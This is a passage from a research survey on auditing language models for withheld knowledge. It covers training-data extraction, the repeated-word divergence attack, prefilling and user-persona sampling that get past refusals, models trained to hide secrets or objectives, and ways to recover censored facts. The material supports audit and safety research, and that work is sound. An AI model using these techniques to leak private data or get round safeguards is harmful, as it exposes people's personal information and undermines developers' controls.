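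*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) reverses the calculation to find which candidate secret makes an observed output most probable. A Qwen3-8B model had one of four PINs in its prompt, or none, and wrote a list of 32 random integers. Based on a single list, the most likely of the five possibilities was correct 64.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Accuracy was still 58.5% after excluding lists that contained the PIN itself. This method works because the tester can put each candidate into the prompt and recompute the probabilities. For a fact in the model's weights, the tester would need a separately trained model for each candidate.

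### Facts that a model can score but does not state

Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of their factual questions and compared several ways of scoring them. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author. Such questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and another language model graded their answers. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. When the samples didn't include the reference answer, the researchers added it to the answers to be scored.

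They scored each candidate by the probability that the model would generate it, with and without adjusting for length. They also described the candidate to the model, asked whether it was correct and measured the probability of the token "True". Finally, they used a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for four of the six candidates were:

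| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Ranking the six candidates by the probability of generating them put the correct answer above the incorrect one in three of the eight pairs. Ranking by the probability of "True" did so in five pairs, and ranking by the classifier's score did so in all eight. Across all the models and question types, the probability of "True" was the best score that used only output probabilities. An auditor who can read probabilities should therefore ask the model to check candidate answers as well as generate them, although a model trained to deny a fact might also learn to reject it when checking.

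The study's most striking result does not support probability-based scoring, because it was the classifier that ranked the correct answer first for the 9% of questions where the model had never produced it. Adding a missing reference answer to the candidates never improved the results for plain generation probability, unsurprisingly, since an answer that fails to appear in 1,000 samples almost always has a very low probability.

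The planted number in *The Secret Sharer* could rank first without appearing in the output because its competitors were random numbers, with little to favour any of them. "BMW" is a strong competitor because the training data links it to "B58" for a different reason. Ranking by probability therefore probably works better for arbitrary secrets, such as codes, than for facts with a plausible, popular wrong answer.

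### Does a membership score show that unlearning worked?

Unlearning changes a trained model to make it behave as if it had never trained on certain data. Developers may use it to remove private or copyrighted text. If it works, a membership test should not distinguish the removed texts from texts the model never trained on.

Lee and colleagues included such a test in their MUSE benchmark. They trained Llama 2 7B on BBC articles from after the model's release and applied eight unlearning methods to some of them. They divided the articles at random into a set to forget, a set to retain and a set that no model trained on, which avoids the date problem of WikiMIA. For comparison, they trained a model without the articles to be forgotten. The score, PrivLeak, uses the AUC of Min-K% at separating the forgotten articles from the unseen ones:

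PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Unusually, an AUC near 0 here means that the model assigns clearly higher probability to the forgotten articles than to the unseen ones, and an AUC near 1 means that it assigns them lower probability. A strongly negative PrivLeak therefore indicates that traces of the articles remain, while a strongly positive one indicates that unlearning has made them abnormally improbable. The target range is −5 to 5.

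| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| NPO, with further training on retained articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability without moving too far from the original model. In the version shown here, it almost ended recitation, and the PrivLeak score indicated that the articles had been forgotten too thoroughly. But on questions about those articles, the model kept about 70% of the original's advantage over the retrained model. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the unwanted text, came very close to PrivLeak's target range because it had ruined the model.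 The model could no longer answer questions about the retained articles either. PrivLeak measures whether an outsider could tell that the articles had been in the training data, so it is a poor guide to whether the model still holds the facts in them.

Critics also doubt that PrivLeak measures membership well. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K%, the attack PrivLeak uses, is sensitive to the choice of texts and can vary widely between random samples. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes membership inference as unsuitable for evaluating unlearning because it typically requires many extra models. Min-K% doesn't need those models, but its weaknesses make PrivLeak less reliable. Researchers still use PrivLeak to compare unlearning methods. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.80 on the news articles for its own method, against more than 100 for NPO and another older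 method.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) proposes testing the metrics on models whose training is known, since a faithful metric should separate models that have the target knowledge from models that lack it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied this test to 20 metrics, using 30 models trained on the data and 30 that were not. Its own activation-based metric ranked first, ahead of a group that included four membership scores.

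### When training pushes the true answer down

Training against a fact can lower the probability of the true answer so far that it ends up near the bottom of the ranking. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured this with facts about people, such as the city linked to each person. It reports log-probabilities in nats, and each drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. In a GPT-2 model that had never learned the facts, the correct answers averaged −9 nats. They averaged −28 and −46 in two models trained to suppress the facts, and −33 and −36 in two that had unlearned them with NPO. With Qwen3, the average was −11.4 for a model that had never learned the facts and about −70 for one trained to suppress them.

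Some of this drop is general damage, because NPO also lowered the log-probabilities of correct answers by 10 to 17 nats for people none of the models had learned about. But a model that never learned a fact would not be expected to rank the true answer below all the others. In the factory example, Tampere might fall to 1,020th place in the suspect model while staying 256th in the control. An auditor who looked only at the top of the list would miss this fall, so large falls deserve as much attention as large rises.

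The reasoning is the same as in the forced-choice tests that *Below-Chance Blindness* borrowed from clinical psychology, but an abnormally low probability for the correct answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than a patient's wrong answers. The low probability suggests that someone trained the model against that answer, but the model may no longer be able to use the fact.

No published experiment appears to have ranked candidate secrets by the probability that a model trained to keep a secret assigns to them. Cywiński and colleagues built such models, but their black-box methods used only sampled text. The closest evidence comes from studies that used output probabilities in other ways.

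Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to tell whether a model that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly was hiding the right answer or did not know it. A detector that used only black-box signals reached an AUC of 0.645 on a Gemma 2 9B model trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present. It reached 0.845 and 0.860 on two models built by other researchers, which gave their wrong answers with low confidence. A separate test used the shape of the output probabilities to distinguish Gemma's honest answers from those it gave when instructed to deceive. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the false answers became more confident. These detectors flag concealment but do not identify the hidden answer, and they work worst when the model gives its false answer confidently.

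*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no candidate list. It runs a fine-tuned model and its base model over the same ordinary web text and compares their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position, it records the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, typically the top 100, and then counts how often each token was recorded. On a Taboo model whose secret word was "smile", the most frequent tokens included "selfies", "photographers" and "photos". An auditor could only guess the secret word from these.

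Kocher and colleagues also tested a Llama 3.3 70B model that researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and had then trained to hide them. The method produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The team had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. Without it, an auditor could use "chocolate" as a lead but would learn very little from a token such as "math". The results also depended on the choice of text, and Spanish or multilingual text produced tokens related to a belief about colour words. The method needs scores for the whole vocabulary from both the fine-tuned model and its base, and few companies give these to outside auditors.

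## How do extraction and divergence attacks make a model emit its training text?

Ranking possible answers requires token probabilities, which many services withhold. Extraction can work from ordinary output, and it gives the auditor a passage to compare with a document instead of a score to interpret. But it works only if the model can reproduce the passage almost word for word. The LiRA experiments showed that training text leaves a statistical trace much more often than a model can reproduce it.

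### Continuing a known passage

In the standard test, called discoverable extraction, the tester gives the model 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) from a training text and lets it generate 50 more. The test succeeds if the new tokens exactly match the next 50 in the original. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose the 50-token threshold in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) after comparing news articles with training collections older than the articles. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this length to be safe.

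Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. The result is the same every time, so one attempt is enough. But greedy decoding can miss memorised text, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They gave Pythia 12B the opening of a training text. For the next 36 tokens, the most probable token was the correct one, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the original text. When the software instead drew each token at random from the 40 most probable ones, weighted by probability, the whole passage appeared in 16.2% of attempts, or about one in six.

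Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how many attempts a passage requires. Let q be the probability that one attempt produces the exact continuation. An attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 1%. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 230 attempts have a 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or about 90%, chance of producing the passage at least once. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen probability p:

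n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

A tester who can read token probabilities can calculate q without making these attempts, because q is the product of the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens, which take only one pass through the model to obtain. The LiRA experiments' figure of 230,000 attempts corresponds to a q of about 1 in 100,000. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the measure to models that do not write strictly from left to right.

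An auditor who sees only the model's text has to sample, and failed attempts are weak evidence that the model can't produce a passage. If q, the chance that one attempt produces the passage, is 0.1%, then 230 attempts will all fail about 79% of the time, even though the model can produce it.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, and sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of measure can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B appeared to leak more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling for any given number of attempts.

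With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by chance. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on 10,000 emails from another collection, which Pythia had not seen. They found that 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The second collection was compiled for testing spam filters, so its emails may be easier or harder to predict than Enron's. Even so, an auditor who samples on this scale should also test passages that the model cannot have seen.

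### Whole books from production models

Commercial chat models are harder to test this way because they answer a message instead of continuing it. Even so, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long stretches of novels from four of them. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, but they eventually produced text too.

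Exact matching is too strict for a whole novel, since one changed word would count as failure. The researchers instead looked for runs of identical words in the same order as in the book, joined runs separated by only a few words, and discarded any resulting block with fewer than 100 matching words. Their score is

near-verbatim recall = (matching words in the remaining blocks) / (words in the book)

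The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the book recovered | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| Longest block, in words | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |

These figures are not a ranking of the models, because each comes from a single run in August or September 2025 and the researchers chose different settings for each model. They mostly picked books that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. As expected, none of the models could continue its opening.

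GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more memorised text when they started from the openings of later chapters, so a refusal does not show that the text is missing from the model.

Checking only for exact wording can miss content that a model reproduces in other words. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, yet its output included the character Ser Waymar and his fight in the snow against the pale Others. Ahmed and colleagues observe that text outside the matching blocks often reproduced a book's plot, themes and character names. An auditor looking for a withheld fact should therefore read the output for its content as well as check it for verbatim matches.

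### Searching without a passage to continue

Discoverable extraction requires the real opening of a training text, which an outsider may not have. In 2020, a team led by Nicholas Carlini tried to extract text from GPT-2 without one. They prompted the model with short snippets from the web and manually searched Google for its outputs. They confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, which Nasr and colleagues estimated to be roughly 0.00001% of the training data.

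The yield was low mainly because it was hard to check the output for matches. Nasr and colleagues used a similar attack, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia as prompts, but automated the search for matches. For models whose training data was secret, they compared the output with nine terabytes of public text. They found 165,628 distinct 50-token sequences in a billion tokens of GPT-2 output that appeared word for word in this collection.

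Random prompts still miss much of what a model has memorised. The researchers knew of 5,010 passages that GPT-Neo 6B could complete when given their true openings. Random prompting recovered only 1,799 of these, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. It also recovered 618 passages that the model had failed to complete from their openings, so the two methods complement each other. An auditor who has the opening of a suspect document should start by prompting the model with it.

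### How one repeated word led ChatGPT out of dialogue

Random prompting extracted little training text from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, only 0.02% belonged to 50-token sequences found in the public collection. The figure was at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the dialogue format. Either ChatGPT had memorised much less, or its chat training kept it from emitting what it had memorised.

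The divergence attack showed that ChatGPT had memorised a lot of its training text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever. It usually repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied from the web. Training text made up about 3% of the output, roughly 150 times as much as with random prompts. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an update of the study, reports 27,171 distinct memorised strings obtained for $200. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long.

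In a follow-up test, the 2023 team took the 1,000 longest strings that ChatGPT had emitted, removed the last 50 tokens of each and asked ChatGPT to complete them. It completed only 3.5% correctly. The Instruct model completed 75%, which suggests that the strings came from pretraining data the two models shared. ChatGPT had already produced every string, so its failures could not mean that it lacked the text. An auditor who relied on ordinary requests would have greatly underestimated how much the model had memorised.

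### How far the attack carries over to other models

OpenAI has since blocked this attack, and the 2025 study reports that it did not work on GPT-4. Other models diverge, but they rarely emit training text when they do. All 12 open models in the study sometimes stopped repeating the word, but the two Pythia models moved on to memorised text in fewer than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B in fewer than 0.14%.

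Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged from its dialogue format in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs came from memorised passages. All of those passages were from 23 documents. The attack cost $113, or about $5 per document, and an auditor could not have chosen which documents appeared.

These results come from models that have since been replaced, so they do not establish how often divergence works on the leading models of 2026. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues described the repeated-word attack as having worked on earlier versions of ChatGPT. It may not work on a current model, and if it failed, an auditor would learn very little about what the model has memorised.

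### Why repetition disrupts a model

ChatGPT diverged only when the repeated word was a single token. Nasr and colleagues studied this effect in the Instruct model, whose token probabilities they could read. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of repeating it again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions.

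Researchers suspected that a long run of one token acts like the marker that separates documents in pretraining. Developers join many documents into one long sequence, so the model learns to ignore the text before each marker. If repetition has a similar effect, the model may ignore the request and begin writing as if at the start of a new document.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to attention, the operation by which a model combines information from the current token and earlier ones. Language models tend to give the first token of a text far more attention than its content deserves. This "attention sink" appears to help them write fluently. In Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that it forms in two steps:

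1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its components mostly attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has no predecessors and can attend only to itself. This gives it a distinctive internal representation.
2. In a later layer, a few neurons respond to that mark by adding very large values to the token's representation. Later layers then give the token a great deal of attention.

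A long run of identical tokens confuses the first step. Each token now has many predecessors, but almost all of them are copies of itself, so combining their information gives nearly the same result as the token alone. The words before the run matter less and less. If the layer gave every token equal attention, a prompt with k opening words and n copies would give the opening words a share of

k / (k + n)

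If the prompt opens with 10 words and each word is one token, that share is half after 10 copies and about 1% after 1,000. Real attention is not spread equally, but Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the representation of its last token approaches the representation that token would have on its own. The model then treats each repeated token as if it were the first token of a text.

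Their experiments support this account. When they switched off the neurons involved, the unusually large values shrank for both the true first token and the repeated ones. Four models with similar neurons needed between 450 and 4,000 repetitions to show the effect. The researchers also designed a correction that stops the neurons from responding to repeated tokens, and it changed three models' scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points. But the account is incomplete even for Llama 2, because repeating some words did not create an attention sink.

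This explains why a model may stop doing its task, but not why it would then recite training text. Yona and colleagues say this part of the mechanism is still unclear. Their example of leakage from Pythia 12B is a short description of 3D printing, which they call a rephrasing of a page in the training data. Because the description is not verbatim and many web pages describe the same process, it is weak evidence that the model had memorised that page.

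### Does uncertainty lead to recitation?

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that separates recitation from ordinary nonsense. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(u) × log₂ p(u), summed over every token u in the vocabulary

Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain of the next token, and about 6.6 bits when it considers 100 tokens equally likely. Ko and colleagues report that when a model diverged, a sustained rise in entropy came before memorised text. Recitation did not seem to occur without such a rise, but they do not claim that the rise is enough to cause it.

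The evidence for this link is mixed. With prompts made of random tokens, entropy averaged 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage, compared with 6.10 bits in outputs without one. With Wikipedia snippets and a fine-tuned model, the gap was much larger, at 7.21 against 3.81 bits. But the lower figures come from the first five tokens of an output, whereas a memorised passage could start anywhere in the output, so some of the difference may come from the position in the text.

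They then built an attack that uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that maximizes the model's average entropy over those tokens. For chat models, they also left out the chat template and fine-tuned the model on questions paired with wrong answers, to weaken its training as an assistant. The table gives the share of 500 outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of known training text.

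| Method | Llama 2 70B (base model) | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 3-Instruct 70B | Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens | 10.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| High-entropy input | 22.2% | 1.2% | – | – |
| High-entropy input after fine-tuning | – | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| The same, allowing up to 10 mismatched tokens | – | 8.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

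On the base model, high-entropy inputs worked about twice as well as random tokens. On Llama 2-Chat, they did no better than random tokens until the researchers fine-tuned the model. After that, the success rate was 2.4% for random tokens and 3.0% for high-entropy inputs, a difference of 3 outputs in 500. Most of the improvement on this model therefore came from fine-tuning, which raises separate problems when an audit relies on it as evidence.

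The paper's headline rates for chat models, 18.8% and 10.6%, include 50-token passages with up to 10 mismatches. That tolerance may be reasonable for measuring copied text, but a mismatch can fall on the detail an auditor needs. In one of the paper's examples, the output and the matching training page are both standard software download notices. The surrounding sentences are nearly identical, but the program's name, size and last update date all differ.

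Ko and colleagues also show that a model can diverge without reciting its training text. Llama 2 70B stopped repeating the requested word in 78% of their 500 tests, but only 0.2% of its outputs contained verbatim training text. So when a model breaks off and writes something strange, that gives an auditor no reason to treat the text as memorized.

### Aiming at a particular suspicion

Nasr and colleagues distinguish targeted extraction, which seeks a particular text, from untargeted extraction, which accepts any training text. Completion can be targeted. In the earlier factory example, an auditor who had the opening of an internal memo could give it to the suspect model, sample several hundred continuations and count how often each town appeared. The opening must not contain the answer, and the auditor would again compare the counts with the control model's. Unlike a privacy researcher, the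 auditor does not need an exact match, since a continuation that names the right town is a useful lead even if its wording differs from the memo's.

Divergence cannot be directed in this way. The choice of repeated word gave only very loose control over what ChatGPT produced. Words such as "book" and "poem" led to passages from novels and whole poems, but most of the memorised text came from ordinary web material, including code, copyright notices, lists of countries and bibliographies. Of about 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, but nobody had chosen whose details would appear.

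Models are more likely to recite passages that appear many times in their training data. A standard licence copied across thousands of websites is therefore much more likely to appear in the output than a fact from a few internal documents. Sampling from only the opening of the chat template also doesn't let the attacker choose which text the model recites, although it may favour text from post-training over text from the web.

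An auditor would also have trouble recognising a secret that the model did emit. Nasr and colleagues identified memorised text by finding it in public datasets, but this missed much of what was on the web. They searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, whereas their nine-terabyte collection contained only 70. A confidential memo would be in neither place, so an auditor without access to the training data would have to pick it out from pages of nonsense and plausible but invented text.

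Membership inference can help narrow the search. Nasr and colleagues found that a score corrected for the text's compressed size helped separate memorised text from the rest, but such a score also favours well-known public text. A divergence attack might still give an auditor with no particular suspicion something to follow up, but it would reveal a specific withheld fact only by luck.

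## Do completion and prefilling recover facts that a model is trained to deny?

An auditor can use completion, prefilling and user persona sampling to test a particular suspicion, which a divergence attack can't do. Like extraction, all three methods exploit the fact that the model is a text predictor, so the auditor gives it text that the wanted answer would naturally follow. If a denial is tied to the assistant's turn, the model may still predict the true answer when someone else in the text is giving it, or when the assistant's reply has already begun to disclose it.

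These methods come only partly from privacy research. Prefilling also comes from work on refusals, which showed that a model may comply with a harmful request it would normally decline if someone else writes the first words of its reply. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) cites this work along with two later uses of prefilling in audits. One made the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledge political topics that its developer had trained it not to discuss, and the other recovered partial hints about a model's hidden objective. User persona sampling came from auditing. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others suggested in 2025 that training a model to keep a secret might affect only what it writes as the assistant, so it could still reveal the secret when writing as the user.

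### How a prefilled opening changes the odds

A model that denies having a secret will almost never begin a reply with "My secret is". Let o be such an opening, s the true secret and q the question. The chance that an ordinary reply starts with the opening and continues with the secret is

P(o, s | q) = P(o | q) × P(s | q, o)

Training against disclosure can make a model very unlikely to begin a reply with words that lead into the secret, but still likely to give the secret after those words. Suppose a model begins a reply with them once in 100,000 attempts, and then gives the true secret 95% of the time. An auditor who only asks the question would need more than 100,000 replies, on average, to see the secret once. If the auditor writes the opening words for the model, the secret appears in 95% of replies.

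The second factor can mislead because a model without a secret also has to write something after "My secret is". Claude Opus 4 invented a goal of making paperclips this way. A prefilled answer is therefore informative only if a control model, given the same opening, would write something else.

### Three kinds of implanted secret

Cywiński and colleagues tested these methods on three kinds of model organism. Two were the Gemma models described earlier: the Taboo model, which gives hints about a secret word, and the model that knows the user's gender. The third was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that receives an instruction in its prompt, such as to answer in the style of a telegram. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. The model follows the instruction but will not reveal it. Each model was also trained to refuse direct requests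 for its secret, using 150 examples of this for each Gemma model and 5,000 for the Llama.

A smaller model acted as the auditor, to imitate a future in which the models under audit are more capable than any model available to oversee them. The auditor was Gemma 3 4B for the word and the gender. For the encoded instruction it was Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64 and so couldn't read the secret in the prompt. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, and GPT-4 scored how close the best of the five was in meaning to the real instruction.

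The researchers used two sets of prompts. "Standard" prompts were ordinary requests, such as for a hint or for advice on posture, and the replies can leak information. In "direct" prompts, the questioner demanded the secret, for instance by claiming that the game was over or that they had system access. The models usually refused these, and the auditor learns nothing from a refusal. The table gives the auditor's scores on direct prompts, out of 100.

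| What the auditor saw besides the question and reply | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Text sampled from the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Tokens from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
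| Reply written with noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Reply to a prompt with many examples of disclosure | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

Prefilling and user persona sampling clearly did best on two of the three secrets, and both need only text. The gender result is more persuasive because it averages over models trained to assume a woman and models trained to assume a man. An opening that pushed every model towards "female" would have scored about 50%.

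The result for the encoded instruction is weaker evidence about withheld knowledge, because the secret was in the prompt and the original Llama could already decode some Base64 before any further training. Prefilling overcame the model's refusal to translate text in its prompt, which is easier than recovering something from its weights. The study compares the original models with the secret-keeping models only for white-box methods, so it does not report how the original models respond to the same prefilled openings.

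Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the opening. Before the main test, the researchers tried ten openings on the gender models. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 88%, and half of the openings scored below 54%, close to chance. The best one had the assistant state the gender it had "concluded" for the user. For user persona sampling, they tried combinations of an assistant's message and the start of the user's answer, and again kept the best. They could pick the best because they knew the secret. An auditor who did not know it would get conflicting answers from the ten openings and have no obvious way to tell which to trust. The auditor could tune the openings on a model organism with a different secret of the same kind. Wording mattered little for the encoded instruction, where all ten openings scored 98% or more.

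### Why the secret word held out

Prefilling stopped the Taboo model from refusing, but the model then usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues suspect that training strongly suppressed the English token for the true word. The prefilled opening therefore made the model likely to name a word, but did not make the true word likely. This resembles the suppressed facts in *Compared to What?*.

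A follow-up test supports this explanation. The researchers asked for the secret word in 20 other languages. The model kept refusing when they only asked, but when they also prefilled its reply, this worked far better than prefilling in English. The translated words were different tokens, which the training had not suppressed. An auditor who suspects a secret of this kind could therefore ask for a translation or a description as well as the word itself.

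User persona sampling may also have failed on this model because the user in the Taboo game does not know the word. In the training conversations for the word "gold", users make wrong guesses such as "diamond", "platinum" and "copper", so a model that imitated them faithfully would often guess wrong.

### How the other methods did

The white-box methods worked better when the task required the model to use its secret. The logit lens reads a middle layer's activations as if the model were about to choose its next token. On standard prompts, where the Taboo model gave hints, the auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the hints alone and 84.0% of the time when it also had the logit-lens tokens. On direct prompts, the auditor guessed the word only 4.1% of the time with logit-lens tokens. A model can refuse without retrieving the word, so its activations at that moment may contain little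 trace of it.

As a control, the researchers extracted the same kinds of information from the original models, which had not been trained to keep the secrets. With logit-lens tokens from the original Gemma, the auditor's score on the secret word fell to 19.4%, because irrelevant tokens distracted it from the hints. With sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that can be labelled in words, the auditor scored 85.4% on the user's gender for the trained models and 50.0% for the original. These controls are good evidence that the signal came from the secret training. They also show that extra material can make a weak auditor do worse.

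Adding random noise to the activations helped little. Some of the small gain came from less coherent text that happened to contain clues, such as emojis associated with one gender. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, had a similar effect. Combining noise with prefilling did no better than prefilling alone on two of the secrets and hardly better on the third.

The prompt full of examples was about 8,000 tokens long and showed an assistant revealing one secret after another. Such prompts tend to work better when they are longer, and this one nearly filled the Gemma models' context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. A version with examples of decoded Base64 worked better on the Llama model, but the researchers left it out because a real auditor wouldn't know what to put in it.

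The models were also simple. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have discovered the secrets through a longer conversation. The experiment shows that the methods can work on a single exchange, but not whether an auditor with more time would need them.

### Facts that censored models suppress

In the second study, Casademunt and colleagues looked at existing censorship rather than knowledge hidden for an experiment. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics that Chinese models tend to censor, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. They sampled five answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To list the true facts, they drew 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and kept claims that appeared at least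 three times and passed a check by another model. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question.

The researchers chose the questions using a score that ranked a refusal above a false answer, so the test leans towards topics on which Qwen asserts falsehoods. This affects how the methods compare. The researchers expect that disabling refusals would have removed most of the censorship if they had chosen questions that the model always refuses.

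The experiments tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller relative, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Assistant prefilling started the model's reply with the question rephrased as the beginning of a statement, which added no new information. Completion used no chat template and gave the model a made-up document in which a censored AI declines to answer the question, and a commentary then introduces an unbiased AI whose answer comes next. Few-shot prompting placed 16 unrelated factual questions before the real one, each paired with a true answer that the same model had given.

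For each method, the researchers pooled ten answers to each question. A fact counts as recovered if the answers state it more often than they contradict it, and as contradicted if the reverse is true. The table gives percentages of all the facts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
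| System prompt asking for honesty or neutrality | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Assistant prefilling | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| User persona sampling | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Completion | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Steering activations towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Removing the direction linked to refusals | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
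| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

On the larger model, completion and few-shot prompting did as well as methods that alter its activations or weights. Repeated questioning without any of these methods also worked fairly well on that model, with ten answers recovering over two-thirds of the facts. Completion also benefited from producing longer texts, which have room for more facts. However, about one in six of its texts from Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one fact.

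In these completions, the model often included false claims as examples of what a censored AI would say, and a keyword search could count them as the model's own account. Some claims by the "unbiased AI" may not be recovered knowledge either, because the document states that the official version is wrong, which encourages the model to write an accusation even if it knows of none. Specific dates and names, such as the year the founder of Falun Gong left China, are better evidence than general statements about repression because they are harder to guess.

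Casademunt and colleagues attribute most of the gain from the few-shot prompt to filling the context with earlier conversation, because random chat exchanges on unrelated subjects also raised the scores noticeably. The examples may therefore not work by setting a standard of honesty. The researchers suggest that censorship training may hold best for the first question in a conversation. Performance peaked at 16 examples and was lower with 32.

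Both methods also worked on much larger models. The researchers tested three such models, using these two methods because they had done best among those that don't need access to weights. The table again shows the share of facts recovered over ten answers.

| Model | Ordinary question | Completion | Few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
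| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

These gains are larger than those on Qwen3-32B, mostly because ordinary questions recovered less. The examples may have helped by leading DeepSeek-R1 to treat the sensitive question as one more in a series of factual questions. Its written reasoning often included a remark that the user had been asking a wide range of them.

### When further training brings the facts out

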